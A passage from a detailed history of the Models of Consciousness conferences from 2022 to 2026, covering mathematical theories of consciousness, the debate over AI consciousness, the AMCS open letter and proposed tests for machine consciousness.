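Lenore Blum spoke directly after Tononi and gave a nearly opposite account of what matters for consciousness. Tononi thinks it is a system's physical causal structure, while Lenore and Manuel Blum think it is how a system processes information, whatever the system is made of. Their Conscious Turing Machine, developed with their son Avrim, takes its simplicity from Alan Turing's model of computation and its architecture from the psychologist Bernard Baars. Baars compared consciousness to a theatre, in which a few items at a time appear on a lit stage before a large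 audience of unconscious processes.

The Blums published a full description in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2022. The audience is a very large set of processors, each with its own speciality, such as recognising faces or monitoring energy. At every clock tick, each processor submits a "chunk" containing a short message and a weight. The weight is positive for good news and negative for bad, and its size is the chunk's intensity.

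The chunks then enter a knockout tournament. In each match, a biased coin flip decides between two neighbouring chunks, with chances proportional to their intensities. The winner moves up a level with the combined intensity of both. With ten million processors, 24 rounds are enough to leave a single chunk, which enters a short-term memory that holds only one chunk at a time. The machine then broadcasts it to every processor. The Blums define conscious awareness as the reception of this broadcast.

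The rule about combined intensity makes the contest fair. For a chunk i with intensity Iᵢ,

probability that i wins = Iᵢ / (sum of all intensities).

Suppose four chunks have intensities 1, 3, 4 and 8, and the first two compete while the last two compete. The chunk with 8 wins its first match with probability 8/12. It then carries the combined intensity of 12 against the other side's 4, and wins with probability 12/16. Its overall chance is the product, 1/2, which is its share of the total intensity of 16. The chunk with 1 has a chance of 1/4 × 4/16, or 1/16. Neither result depends on where in the tree a chunk starts, so starting next to a much stronger chunk does not reduce a faint but important signal's chance of winning.

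After the broadcast, processors that turn out to have been wrong learn to give their chunks less weight. Two processors that often prove useful to each other form a direct link, so they can cooperate without using the stage. In the model, this is how a skill such as riding a bicycle stops needing attention.

Manuel Blum used the machine to explain why people in great pain can't sleep, although sleep would help them heal. In the published model, a sleep processor brings on sleep by raising its own intensity until almost nothing else reaches the stage. Severe pain also has a very high intensity, so it still wins some of the contests to reach the stage. This explanation depends on assigning pain a high intensity, and it would apply equally well to a fire alarm in a building's control system.

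That is also the main difficulty with the definition of awareness. A broadcast explains why information becomes available throughout a system, but it is not obvious why receiving one should feel like anything. Part of the Blums' answer is Brainish, their name for the language in which the processors communicate. Paul Pu Liang, also of Carnegie Mellon, described an attempt to build it with machine learning. Separate encoders turn words, images and sounds into points in a common space, where the program combines them, and decoders turn the result into predictions or back into raw data. Liang tested this on real collections of images, text and audio. Such tests can show that a shared code is useful, but a system could use such a code without experiencing anything.

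Wiese discussed this problem in a talk that named the Conscious Turing Machine as an example. A model simple enough to cover every conscious being will usually also cover systems that are not conscious, and one detailed enough to exclude those systems may fit only humans. Wiese thought simple models were still worth having because they can identify which features of a detailed brain mechanism matter to the explanation. I think this is the best argument for the Blums' machine, though it is a weaker claim than saying the machine would be conscious.

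Supporters of IIT reject even the premise. According to work that Justin Sampson of San Francisco State University discussed, an ordinary computer simulating a system does not have the same causal structure as that system, so by IIT's standard the computer need not share the system's consciousness. Sampson himself analyzed the computer's memory bits instead of its transistors and found that different ways of writing a program may produce different causal structures. Some programs might then be conscious because of how their bits affect one another, not because they broadcast anything.

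### A morning on AI, and an afternoon for guests

Thursday morning's talks were about consciousness and artificial intelligence, twelve weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Kanai, who runs the Tokyo company Araya, started from the same theatre model as the Blums but proposed building it from neural networks. A network trained on images and one trained on text each represent their material in a "latent space", where similar items lie close together. Kanai and Rufin VanRullen planned to connect such spaces through a shared one and train the system to translate between them without matched examples. Each specialist network could then use information from any other. Kanai concluded that consciousness had evolved into a platform for general-purpose intelligence.

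Arthur Juliani of Microsoft Research tested a related intuition, common in films, that machines will become aware and highly intelligent at the same moment. Juliani compared three theories of what consciousness does: the global workspace, attention schema theory (the brain keeps a simplified model of its own attention) and information generation theory (the brain can generate scenes that are not in front of it). Each theory connects consciousness with some general ability. Juliani judged the AI of 2022 far from general intelligence but found that it had begun to include parts of the functions all three describe. An agent that combined these functions could do something like mental time travel, which people do when they remember last summer or imagine the next one.

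Joscha Bach, then at Intel Labs, denied that consciousness is a property of physical systems. In Bach's "virtualism" it belongs to a simulation that a system runs to control its own attention, much as a character belongs to a story and not to the paper it is printed on. Human consciousness would then be simulated too, which would undercut the usual objection to conscious computers, that a simulated storm makes nobody wet. Ruairidh Battleday of Princeton asked how much computation such self-modelling would need. Many tasks in perception and thought are NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every large case quickly. Battleday looked for conditions under which a system could meet the demands of consciousness and still run on a computer. NP-hardness alone does not rule this out, since approximate answers may be enough for a brain or a program.

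These speakers mostly discussed what consciousness does. A machine could do all of that, and it would still be unclear whether the machine feels anything. The society addressed that question in public statements the following year.

The organisers had invited a small number of guests from foundations and Silicon Valley for the day. In the afternoon they put on an Oxford-led "showcase" for them, a private introduction to what the organisers called one of the most exciting new sciences in years. While the guests were there, the philosopher Carolyn Dicey Jennings argued in the main hall that "emergence", a concept central to many theories of consciousness, had not delivered the insight its users promised.

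Grindrod gave the main showcase talk, on a way to simulate a cortex with much less computation. Each column of about 10,000 neurons behaves like a clock with roughly ten hands, and a signal from one column resets the hands of another. A million such clocks could stand in for ten billion neurons, which reduces the number of parts to simulate about a thousandfold. The internal states that Grindrod had linked to feelings in 2019 also appeared in these systems, where they prepare the system for its next input. The saving in computation does not depend on the link to feelings.

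### Predictive processing in diagrams

Tull had already rewritten IIT in the language of category theory, and at Stanford did the same for predictive processing, the theory that the brain constantly guesses the causes of its sensory input and corrects those guesses. The brain's "generative model" combines how likely each cause is beforehand with how likely each cause is to produce a given sensation. Suppose you hear a rustle in a hedge where there is a cat one time in five and otherwise only wind. If a cat makes this noise nine times in ten and the wind makes it one time in ten, then by Bayes's rule the chance of a cat is 0.18/(0.18 + 0.08), or about 69%.

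A brain with millions of possible causes can't calculate this exactly. It is supposed instead to start with some belief q and improve it by reducing the "free energy",

F(q) = D(q, exact answer) − ln p(sensation),

where D is the relative entropy between the current belief and the exact answer, and the last term is how surprising the sensation was. If you stay with your initial 20%, F is about 1.86. If you move to 69%, D vanishes and F falls to 1.35, its minimum. In Karl Friston's version, active inference, an organism can also act to make its predictions come true.

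Tull drew all this in string diagrams, the same kind of wires and boxes as before, but here each wire is a variable and each box is a step involving chance. The first box outputs the hidden cause. Its wire splits in two, and one copy enters a second box, which outputs the sensation. Perception requires a box running the other way, from sensation to cause. Diagrams can be joined to make larger models. In a 2023 paper, *Active Inference in String Diagrams*, Tull, Kleiner and Toby St Clere Smithe proved that free energy is compatible with this joining, so it can apply at every level of a model.

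IIT now had a formulation in the same language, so the two theories could be compared. Both compare two descriptions and measure the gap between them. In IIT, the wires stand for parts of the physical system, and the gap is what is lost when the system is cut. In predictive processing, they stand for things in the world as the organism models it, and the gap is between the organism's belief and the best belief available. IIT also maps the diagram to an experience, while predictive processing has no such map unless someone adds one. Moritz Kriegleder of the University of Vienna made much the same complaint in a parallel session, saying that reducing uncertainty may describe how a mind works, but the free energy principle leaves open what consciousness is.

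### Agents before space and time

Hoffman, a cognitive scientist at the University of California, Irvine, started instead with conscious agents. He and the mathematician Chetan Prakash, who had spoken about such agents at Oxford, try to derive physics from them. In their model, each agent has a set of possible experiences and a set of possible actions. Tables of probabilities govern how the world affects the agent's experience, how experience leads to a decision, and how the decision changes the world. The world consists of other agents, and space and time, like objects, are part of the interface.

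Any theory of this kind must explain how small subjects could combine into a large one, which philosophers call the combination problem. Hoffman's solution uses the long-run behaviour of the probability tables. For example, an agent with two experiences might stay in the first with probability 0.9 and move to the second with probability 0.1, or stay in the second with probability 0.8 and move to the first with probability 0.2. Over many steps the starting point matters less and less, and in the limit both rows of the table become (2/3, 1/3). The number of independent rows, called the table's "rank", has then dropped from two to one. Hoffman interprets this drop as the fusion of subjects and of their experiences. For two agents the possible fusions form a line, for three a triangle, and so on.

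The mathematics is correct, but it applies to almost any process of this type, so it can't justify the interpretation by itself. For example, if tomorrow's weather depends only on today's, a forecast for a distant day will be the same whether or not it is raining now, but this doesn't mean that rain and sunshine have fused.

Hoffman then connected the agents to particle physics. Permutations describe how agents fuse, and the same permutations label regions of a geometric space that physicists use to calculate how particles scatter. Prakash was more cautious, asking how the two are related and saying that an answer would open a path from mind to body. Much work would still remain, because the physicists' geometry works best for a simplified theory that does not describe the particles we observe.

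The argument that objects are only an interface is based on evolution. In Hoffman and Prakash's models, creatures that see only what matters for survival drive out those that see the truth. The philosopher Jeffrey Bagwell objected in *Synthese* in 2023 that the argument defeats itself, because biologists learned about evolution by looking at fossils and animals, and the argument implies that such observations can't be trusted. Hoffman had already answered this charge by saying that the argument needs only the abstract logic of variation, inheritance and selection, not real fossils or DNA. His reply removes the contradiction, but without the fossils and animals, it is hard to see why we should still believe that this kind of selection ever shaped our perception.

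## Oxford 2023 and Bamberg 2024: artificial intelligence becomes a main theme

Artificial intelligence had taken up one morning at Stanford. Less than eight months later, on 26 April 2023, the AMCS published an open letter, *The Responsible Development of AI Agenda Needs to Include Consciousness Research* (2023). ChatGPT had come out in the meantime, and in March another open letter had called for a pause in training the largest models. The AMCS letter asked the technology industry, scientists and society as a whole to speed up research on consciousness, and took no position on a pause.

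The signatories argued that AI was advancing much faster than anyone's understanding of it. Artificial neural networks already borrow from the cortex, and the signatories thought developers would inevitably copy more of the brain's higher-level organisation, so machines with feelings no longer belonged to science fiction. A conscious machine would probably have new abilities, and would also have a place in our moral thinking. Researchers need tests for consciousness that work on artificial systems, and the signatories thought such tests would require better mathematical models.

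Some of these steps are weak. Copying the brain's organisation in software produces consciousness only if that kind of organisation is what matters, and supporters of IIT deny this. The signatories also gave little reason to expect consciousness to bring new abilities, except that AI systems had surprised their makers before. But the request for research doesn't depend on either claim, only on the fact that nobody knows the answers.

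More than 150 people signed, including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and the neuroscientists Karl Friston and Anil Seth. Many other signatories, such as Kanai, Bach, Grindrod and Barrett, had spoken at the conferences. Seth wrote in Nautilus that he signed partly out of concern that people assume intelligence and consciousness go together because they themselves have both. The press soon covered the letter. Zoe Kleinman, in the BBC's *AI creators must study consciousness, experts warn*, added that most experts thought AI was far from having feelings. The Fox News headline, *Experts warn AI creators should study human consciousness in open letter*, was somewhat misleading, since the signatories wanted tools for systems that are not human.

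On 28 September Lenore Blum, Kleiner and Mason, as the society's president, chair and vice chair, made a similar case to the United Nations, which was setting up an advisory body on AI. They listed seven topics on which consciousness matters for governing AI: safety, ethics, regulation, legislation, analysis, public perception and social unrest, and "opportunities and choices". In the conclusion, which the Association for Mathematical Consciousness Science made public, they wrote that science does not know whether any AI system is conscious or ever will be, and that finding the boundary between conscious and unconscious systems is urgent. They also said that spending was extremely imbalanced and that a very small shift in the world's research budgets would transform their field. Within days, the UN office confirmed that their paper would serve as "foundational material" for the advisory body.

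Other writers think this kind of concern is misdirected. In Tech Policy Press' *Suffering is Real. AI Consciousness is Not*, McNeill and Tucker responded to a later open letter from the company Conscium about the welfare of AI systems that might be conscious. They suspected that the letter was essentially an advertisement, and an attempt to get ahead of regulation by offering voluntary principles. The charge about regulation doesn't fit the AMCS, which offered no such principles. The charge of advertising fits a little better, because the society's officers were asking for money for their own field and recommending their own association as an adviser. The philosopher Tom McClelland, quoted by the University of Cambridge, objects instead that there is growing evidence that prawns can suffer, that people kill about half a trillion of them a year, and that testing a prawn for consciousness is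 far easier than testing a computer. This is an argument about priorities, and it would support more research on consciousness if some of the funding went to research on prawns.

### Back to Oxford, then Bamberg

The series returned to Oxford between the letter and the UN submission. MoC4 ran from 4 to 8 September 2023 at the Mathematical Institute, again hosted by OMCAN. The Oxford Mathematical Institute (2023) named five of its members who took part: Penrose, Kremnitzer, Grindrod, Mason and Marcus du Sautoy, a mathematician known for popular books. Tim Palmer, Paul Azzopardi and Kenneth Shinozuka came from elsewhere in the university. The organisers put recordings of these speakers' talks online, along with many others. A levy on registration fees again paid for carbon offsets, this time for 222.4 tonnes, about a tenth less than for Stanford.

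In its notice, the institute gave a new reason for the conference. In 2019 Kleiner had wanted to uncover the structure beneath existing theories. The institute now wrote that big technology companies had the stated goal of building artificial general intelligence, and that science urgently needed to know where the boundary between conscious and unconscious systems lies. The UN submission nine days earlier had used almost the same wording. Penrose, Kremnitzer, Grindrod, Mason and Palmer had all been invited speakers in 2019, so the argument for the field had changed more than Oxford's role in it.

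AI became an official theme at MoC5, held in Bamberg from 30 September to 4 October 2024. DGPhil's *Models of Consciousness 5 (MoC5)* (2024) listed three themes: consciousness of artificial intelligence, mathematical structure and spaces of conscious experiences, and minimal phenomenal experience (MPE), the simplest form of conscious experience. The society organised the meeting with the Centre for Philosophy and AI Research (PAIR) and the MPE project, which held its third annual meeting within the conference. According to the University of Bamberg's *Models of Consciousness 5* (2024), the programme also included discussion sessions on open questions, which the series had held since 2019. TUHH's *Nihat Ay is giving an invited talk at "Models of Consciousness 2024"* (2024) reported that the mathematician Nihat Ay was an invited speaker. Ay works at Hamburg University of Technology (TUHH),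 as did Carlotta Langer, who had spoken at Stanford. On 1 October the organisers held a public evening on AI consciousness.

### A theorem against conscious AI

The best-known formal argument on the first theme from within the society is a theorem by its board chair and a physicist then at Utrecht. In *If consciousness is dynamically relevant, artificial intelligence isn't conscious*, Kleiner and Ludwig (2023) tried to settle whether AI is conscious without choosing a theory of consciousness or looking at how any AI system works. Their argument uses only one assumption about consciousness and some facts about computer chips.

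The assumption is that consciousness is "dynamically relevant", meaning that it makes a difference to what a system does next. They explain this with a car. Suppose a theory predicts the car's path from the steering wheel and the pedals. A heavy box in the boot will change the path, although the theory doesn't mention it, while the colour of the seats will not. The load is dynamically relevant and the colour isn't. For consciousness, the definition is

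S is conscious ⇒ k_M ≠ k_P,

where k_M is the path of the system's physical states according to a theory of consciousness, and k_P is their path according to a physical theory alone. The argument then has three premises:

1. Manufacturers verify their processors, and this rules out or suppresses anything that would change how they compute.
2. If consciousness is dynamically relevant and an AI system is conscious, something changes how that system computes.
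3. AI systems run on processors of this kind.

It follows that if consciousness is dynamically relevant, AI systems are not conscious. The first premise describes ordinary industrial practice. Engineers simulate a chip's design before production and test the silicon afterwards, both times checking that the physical device does what the computational description requires.

The second premise looks the easiest to deny, because consciousness might affect some electrons in a chip without ever changing the value of a bit. Kleiner and Ludwig reply that the question of AI consciousness is about the computation. If a computation is conscious, then every physical process that carries it out must be conscious too, including a chip that behaves exactly as standard quantum physics predicts. But according to the definition, a conscious system never behaves exactly as physics alone predicts, so assuming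 that the AI is conscious leads to a contradiction.

They believe in dynamical relevance because of how consciousness is studied in the laboratory. In a typical experiment, a volunteer presses a button when she sees a picture. If seeing it consciously made no difference to the button press or to her brain signals, neither could be evidence about her experience, and a science of consciousness would be impossible.

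Kleiner and Ludwig consider several objections. One is that real chips have faults. They reply that these faults are mostly random, while any influence of consciousness should be systematic. They accept that the theorem might not apply to quantum computers if consciousness plays a part in quantum measurement, roughly as in Kremnitzer's collapse model.

A more serious objection is that the laboratory example needs a weaker assumption than the theorem does. If pain is a physical process in the brain, it makes a difference to whether someone presses a button. But a complete physics would include that process and predict the press correctly, so the two paths in the definition would be the same. Kleiner and Ludwig try to cover this case with a lemma that if consciousness makes a difference relative to a coarse theory, it also does so relative to every more fundamental one. Their own car example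 contradicts this, because the load makes a difference relative to the simple theory, which omits it, but not relative to a full mechanical theory, which includes it and predicts the path correctly. The lemma holds only if the finer theory always reproduces the coarser theory's predictions, which their framework explicitly does not require. The theorem therefore applies to views on which consciousness changes what fundamental physics predicts. Someone who thinks consciousness is part of ordinary physics can accept the example of the volunteer and her button and still reject the conclusion.

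The argument does not apply to IIT either, but for a different reason. IIT's algorithm takes a system's physical behaviour as given and calculates an experience from it, so in the mathematics, consciousness has no effect on that behaviour. Kleiner and Ludwig consider this a fault in IIT's mathematics and want it revised.

The Blums reached the opposite conclusion in *AI Consciousness is Inevitable* (2024). They argue that their Conscious Turing Machine, a simple design that someone could build, has features that are essential according to many of the leading theories, such as a model of the world that improves through prediction and feedback. This argument is persuasive to the extent that those features are sufficient for consciousness, which their critics dispute. Lenore Blum and Kleiner had both signed the UN submission, and their disagreement is consistent with its statement that science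 doesn't yet know the answer.

### What makes a colour space more than a map?

The second theme continues Kleiner's question from 2019 about which mathematical structure experience has. Colour is the standard example. Each point in a colour space is a colour as someone experiences it (not a wavelength or a paint), and the distance between two points represents how different the colours look. To measure the distances, researchers show people pairs of colours and ask them to rate the difference. Suppose someone rates red and orange as 2 apart, orange and yellow as 2 apart, and red and yellow as 4 apart. Three points on a line fit these ratings, with orange in the middle. With more colours, a line is not enough, so a computer searches for positions in two or three dimensions whose distances match the ratings as closely as possible.

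For the result to be a "metric space", the distances must obey three rules. The distance is zero only between colours that look identical, it is the same in both directions, and a detour is never shorter than the direct route. A red–yellow rating of 5 would have broken the third rule, because the route through orange is only 4.

Even if the ratings obey the rules for distances, it doesn't follow that the experience of colour is itself a metric space. Kleiner and Ludwig explain why in *What is a Mathematical Structure of Conscious Experience?* The same distances multiplied by any positive number also obey the rules, so by the same reasoning experience would have infinitely many metrics at once. The problem is worse for topology, which deals with nearness without distances. Without ever looking at a colour, a mathematician can define one topology that isolates every colour from all the others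 and another that divides the colours into two arbitrary groups. Both are legitimate topologies, but they contradict each other.

Kleiner and Ludwig propose a stricter test, under which a structure belongs to experience when some aspect of the experience changes in exactly those cases where the structure breaks. If an orange chip is the reference, with a red chip on the left and a blue one on the right, the right chip looks less similar to the orange than the left chip does. Swapping the red and the blue reverses this relation in the experience, and also reverses the mathematical order that represents it. Replacing red with yellow and blue with green changes neither, because the right chip is still the less similar one. The ordering of colours by similarity to a reference therefore passes the test, on the assumption that the ordering is consistent. This means that if blue is less similar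 to orange than green is, and green less than yellow, then blue is also less similar than yellow. Kleiner and Ludwig admit that only experiments can establish this for all colours.

Exact distances do not pass the test, because a metric uses real numbers. Mathematicians usually construct these from infinite sequences of fractions, and Kleiner and Ludwig find nothing in experience that corresponds to such a sequence. This argument depends too much on one way of constructing the numbers, since mathematicians can also define them by the rules they obey. A simpler objection is that most people can see that blue is further from orange than red is, but probably no one sees it as 2.83 times further. Theorists can still use the distances as a tool, and the colour-matching experiment presented at Stanford showed how useful similarity ratings can be. The problem matters more for IIT, where distances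 and scaling are supposed to describe the experience itself.

### Experience with almost no content

The third theme concerns experiences that, unlike colours, have hardly any qualities to compare. Some meditators report periods of being awake and aware without thoughts, perceptions or a sense of self. Researchers on minimal phenomenal experience (MPE) ask whether this is consciousness in its simplest form, and their main evidence is these reports.

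These reports are a problem for some theories of the brain. In *Of hidden springs and endless oceans*, presented at Bamberg, the neuroscientist Ronald Sladky of the University of Vienna discussed two theories that explain experience through how an organism regulates itself. Anil Seth's emphasises the insular cortex, which helps track the state of the body, and Mark Solms's emphasises regions deep below the cortex. Sladky argued that both need some kind of self-model, which seems to be missing in MPE.

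Sladky's solution, which he called speculative, is that the brain has two networks with different evolutionary origins. One grew out of the system for smell, around the amygdala, and models the body and self in everyday life. The other grew around the hippocampus and supports less self-centred thought. If nothing surprising comes in from the body or the world, and no memories come up by themselves, the first network has nothing to engage it. The second might then produce an experience of the world without a self. Scanning experienced meditators could test the idea, because the first network should be quieter during these episodes than during ordinary rest.

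The reports themselves are harder to check. People give them afterwards, from memory, and a person who remembers an experience without content must have remembered something about it. Many meditators have also learned from teachers and books what to expect. Even so, MPE is a useful case for mathematical work. Kleiner and Ludwig build the structure of experience from relations between its aspects, so an experience with almost no aspects would have very little structure in their approach.

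### BAMΞ

The Bamberg Mathematical Consciousness Science Initiative (BAMΞ) is also based in Bamberg. It supports research on consciousness wherever mathematical questions arise, and compares its field's role to that of theoretical physics within physics. It organises its work in "sprints", which typically last two months and each address one open question. A sprint combines a residency programme for visitors with workshops, talks and discussions that are mostly open to people online. BAMΞ's *Research activities* lists three sprints for 2025–26, on mathematical phenomenology (the formal description of experience), the theory of measurement, and AI consciousness.

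The AI sprint took up the society's 2023 request for tests that work on artificial systems. BAMΞ's *C-Tests Workshop*, from 8 to 10 June 2026, brought together proposals for detecting consciousness in machines, animals, infants and lab-grown brain tissue. Lucia Melloni described two difficulties in her abstract. Researchers can check a test on adult humans, where everyone agrees about who is conscious, but have no independent way to check it on anything else. And even a test that gives consistent results might be detecting learning or information processing that merely accompanies consciousness in us. Kleiner proposed a partial solution that uses measurements of other variables that vary along with the test. Existing tests look for some ability or brain state and rely on a known link between it and consciousness, but his method doesn't require anyone to know beforehand how the variables relate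 to consciousness. He borrowed the mathematics from evaluation research in psychology and worked through infant consciousness as a theoretical example. Jonathan Birch, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, thought studying insects offered the best chance of understanding consciousness in the next 50 years.

The initiative overlaps heavily with the society. All four people who started the 2023 letter (Lenore Blum, Kleiner, Mason and Lorenz) are members of BAMΞ. It calls the conferences a central forum for the field but says that the field still lacks "a dedicated institutional home", which it hopes to provide. So far it has mainly brought together researchers from other universities for a few days or weeks at a time.

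## Sapporo 2025 and Copenhagen 2026

The sixth conference, MoC6, was the first in Asia. It ran from 30 September to 4 October 2025 at Hokkaido University in Sapporo, hosted by the university's Center for Human Nature, Artificial Intelligence, and Neuroscience (CHAIN). Prentner, by then at ShanghaiTech University, was the main organiser. In *reflections on Models of Consciousness 6*, Prentner (2025) recalled that the team had expected a workshop of about 40 people, but nearly 100 came, from five continents. Researchers from Japan, South Korea and China made up a significant part of the audience.

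CHAIN, at Hokkaido University, was a natural host. Two months after the first Oxford conference, it had held *Adventures in Consciousness Science*, a symposium on philosophy, neuroscience, AI and robotics. Shigeru Taguchi and Yuko Ishihara took part in that symposium and returned as invited speakers in 2025. Taguchi also led a research project on altered states of consciousness. At one of its meetings, *意識変容の現象学* (2022), he and the mathematician Hayato Saigo presented a category-theoretic approach to time and the self. In July 2024 the centre held another symposium, *Aware and Alive*, on the part that the body and first-person description should play in consciousness science.

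The Bamberg research initiative BAMΞ and ShanghaiTech's Institute of Humanities co-organised the conference, according to the University of Bamberg's *Bamberg Mathematical Consciousness Science Initiative (BAMΞ)*. PhilEvents' *Models of Consciousness 6* lists Prentner, Kleiner, Mason, Lorenz, Wiese, Keisuke Suzuki, Joanna Szczotka and Camilo Miguel Signorelli as the organising committee, and Lenore Blum, Durham and Kremnitzer as the advisory board. Although the series had moved to a new continent, these lists include all six members of the 2019 team.

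The eight invited speakers were Taguchi, Ishihara, Susan Schneider, Takashi Ikegami, Miguel Aguilera, Tom Froese, Ryota Kanai and Fernando Rosas. The programme also had 44 talks in parallel sessions, six lightning talks and four "showcase" talks. The showcase talks were applicants' talks that the organisers had picked for a longer slot with nothing else running at the same time. The showcase at Stanford, by contrast, had been private.

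The conference had eight discussion sessions, as in 2019, and participants again proposed and voted on the topics online. Most sessions followed an invited lecture and split into small groups, which the speaker could join as an ordinary participant. Three of the most popular questions were whether mathematics is indispensable or a distraction in describing experience, whether quantum models are useful for studying it, and whether consciousness requires biology. These closely match the conference's three themes of mathematized phenomenology, quantum approaches and artificial consciousness.

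### Describing experience, and the brain that has it

Prentner mentions category-theoretic accounts of the unity of consciousness among the subjects of the invited lectures. This unity is one subject of phenomenology, the careful description of experience from the first-person point of view, in a tradition that the philosopher Edmund Husserl founded. For example, someone looking at a red ball and a blue cube experiences the red as belonging with the round shape and the blue with the square one, not just four separate qualities.

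A small example shows what category theory can contribute. Suppose a visual system registers three colours at four places, which gives 12 possibilities, and separately registers two shapes at the same four places, which gives eight. There are 96 ways to pair these possibilities, but 72 of them put the colour and the shape in different places. The remaining 24, one for each coloured shape in each place, form what mathematicians call a "pullback". They define it entirely by its relations to the colours, shapes and places, so the same definition works for spaces, networks and other structures more complicated than lists.

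This precisely describes what it means for two aspects of an experience to belong together. But a shop's database performs the same operation when it matches customers to orders by account number, and nobody thinks the database has a unified experience. The formalism is therefore useful for stating what needs explaining, but it doesn't provide the explanation.

Another subject was the behaviour of large brain networks far from equilibrium. A system is in equilibrium, in the relevant sense, if a film of it would look equally plausible played backwards. Imagine a system with three states arranged in a circle. At each step it moves clockwise with probability 0.8 and anticlockwise with probability 0.2. A second system moves each way with probability 0.5. Both spend a third of their time in each state, so counting states can't distinguish them, but only the first has a preferred direction. The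 size of the difference between forwards and backwards is

0.8 × log₂(0.8/0.2) + 0.2 × log₂(0.2/0.8) = 1.2 bits per step,

and for the second system it is zero.

This calculation quickly becomes impossible for a brain, since even 100 on-off neurons have about 10³⁰ joint states. Aguilera had worked on this problem with Amin Moosavi and Hideaki Shimazaki, and in a 2021 paper in *Nature Communications* they brought several approximations into one framework for networks where one neuron can affect another without being affected equally in return.

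There is some evidence that distance from equilibrium is connected with consciousness. Yonatan Sanz Perl and colleagues reported in *Physical Review E* in 2021 that brain activity in monkeys and humans was closer to equilibrium in deep sleep and under anaesthesia than in waking. But a beating heart is also far from equilibrium, so being far from equilibrium may be something that waking brains need without explaining why they are conscious.

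### Quantum models without a quantum brain

The Association for Mathematical Consciousness Science asked speakers on the quantum theme of *Models of Consciousness 2025* to consider whether quantum approaches have any advantage over classical ones, and to examine the assumptions that make quantum theory seem relevant. One such assumption in Orch OR, the theory that Penrose and Hameroff presented in 2019, is that understanding cannot be a computation.

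Some quantum models do not need an assumption of this kind. The programme included a short session on quantum cognition and Buddhism. Researchers in quantum cognition use the probability rules of quantum theory to describe judgements, and most do not claim that anything quantum happens in neurons. Their preferred evidence is that people's answers to two questions can depend on which is asked first.

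In the simplest model, a person's state of mind is an arrow in a plane, and "yes" to each question is a direction. The chance of a yes is the squared cosine of the angle between the arrow and that direction, and after a yes the arrow points in that direction. Suppose the arrow starts at 0°, "yes" to question A is at 30°, and "yes" to question B is at 60°. The chance of two yeses is 0.75 × 0.75, or about 0.56, if A comes first, but 0.25 × 0.75, or about 0.19, if B does.

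A classical model can produce the same effect if the first question changes the person's mood or reminds them of something. The quantum model also makes a stricter prediction, that the chance of giving the same answer to both questions, whether yes or no, does not depend on their order. In the example, it is 0.75 either way. Zheng Wang and colleagues checked this prediction against 70 national surveys in the United States and reported in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2014 that it held closely. This is a good reason to take the model seriously as an account of how people answer questions, but it is much weaker evidence about experience, since a person's answers could follow this pattern whatever answering the questions feels like.

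### Bodies, biology and tests

Ikegami's group at the University of Tokyo studies artificial consciousness using Alter3, an android powered by compressed air, with 43 axes of movement and cameras in its eyes. When the researchers connected it to a large language model, the model could turn an instruction such as "take a selfie" into a sequence of movements, although nobody had programmed that gesture.

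Alter3, which has a body but isn't alive, helps separate two ideas that people often confuse. Some researchers think an LLM can't be conscious because it has no body with which to act and sense the results. Others think it would have to be alive, with a metabolism and a need to stay alive. Engineers could supply a body if that were enough, but robotics won't help if life is necessary. Appropriate behavior doesn't show which view is right, because both sides can expect it from a well-made robot.

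Researchers therefore want a test that does not rely on ordinary behaviour. Schneider, a philosopher at Florida Atlantic University, had earlier proposed one with the astrophysicist Edwin Turner. They would ask a machine about ideas that anyone with experiences can easily grasp, such as surviving the death of the body or swapping bodies with someone else. The machine must not have learned about consciousness from people, or it could repeat what they say. Today's LLMs fail this condition because their training text is full of human descriptions of inner life.

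Prentner has proposed three "SLP-tests", and the University of Bamberg's *BAMΞ AI Consciousness Sprint* includes his talk on them. The first concerns how a system talks about its own point of view, the second the structures that emerge inside it, and the third whether those structures resemble the structure of experience. Adding the second and third improves on relying on conversation alone. But the third test needs an agreed account of the structure of experience, which the phenomenologists and mathematicians at the conference were still trying to work out.

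According to Prentner, the main organiser, the discussions in Sapporo showed that experts were divided about AI consciousness and that no single test was sufficient. He added that everyone agreed on the need for "architectural transparency and ethical prudence". This agreement commits them to little, because supporters of every theory can favour openness and caution. The report of agreement is also Prentner's own impression, and he mentions no formal vote.

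### Copenhagen instead of Shanghai

While preparing the 2024 conference, the University of Bamberg named Shanghai as the venue for 2026. The society instead announced MoC7 for 12 to 16 October 2026 at the University of Copenhagen, and did not explain the change in its announcements. These came out before the meeting, so the details below are the organisers' plans.

The invitation to *Models of Consciousness 2026* at the University of Copenhagen came from the Centre for the Philosophy of AI, the Centre for Subjectivity Research, the Department of Computer Science and the Department of Psychology. The four themes were philosophical foundations; methodologies and measurements; AI, LLMs and consciousness science; and phenomenology and applied phenomenology. The 2024 and 2025 themes did not name LLMs. Quantum approaches were no longer listed, and for the first time in three years no theme mentioned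 mathematics, although the list was not meant to be exhaustive.

Two of the themes suited research already under way in Copenhagen. The Centre for Subjectivity Research runs an annual course for doctoral students, and the topics in the University of Copenhagen's *Copenhagen Summer School in Phenomenology and Philosophy of Mind* include Husserl and LLMs. The university's 2025 workshop, *Models of experience and implications for AI*, was about whether mathematics can capture the structure of experience and how that structure might compare with that of AI systems. It also included artistic models, which the Oxford founders had not attempted.

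The list of people in DGPhil's *Models of Consciousness conference (MoC7) 2026* shows the same shift:

| | Sapporo 2025 | Copenhagen 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Organising committee | 8 people | 11 people |
| New on the committee | – | Emanuela Yeung, Anna Eiserbeck, Moritz Kriegleder, Ian Durham |
| Advisory board | Lenore Blum, Ian Durham, Yakov Kremnitzer | Lenore Blum, Yakov Kremnitzer, Dan Zahavi, Victoria Southgate, Anders Søgaard, Tone Roald, Andreas Roepstorff, Katrin Heimann |

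The 2025 board consisted of two mathematicians and a physicist. Six people joined in 2026. Zahavi is a leading philosopher of phenomenology, Southgate studies the minds of infants, Roald is a psychologist, and Søgaard is a computer scientist. Roepstorff is an anthropologist who also works in neuroscience, and Heimann uses detailed interviews to study experience. Lorenz was the only member of the 2019 team on neither list.

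Signorelli, listed first on the committee, works in Copenhagen. He, Prentner and the philosopher Ignacio Cea had argued that a model of consciousness must explain both the objective signs of an experience and its subjective structure. If they are right, a conference on such models needs people who know how to study that structure, and the new board had several.

PhilEvents' *Models of Consciousness 7* lists eight speakers, whose affiliations include Tel Aviv University, University College London and the universities of Helsinki and British Columbia. The Institute of Noetic Sciences' *The Science of Consciousness 2026* advertised an older and larger conference in San Diego for the same week, so people had to choose between the two major autumn meetings.

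### An attempt at consensus

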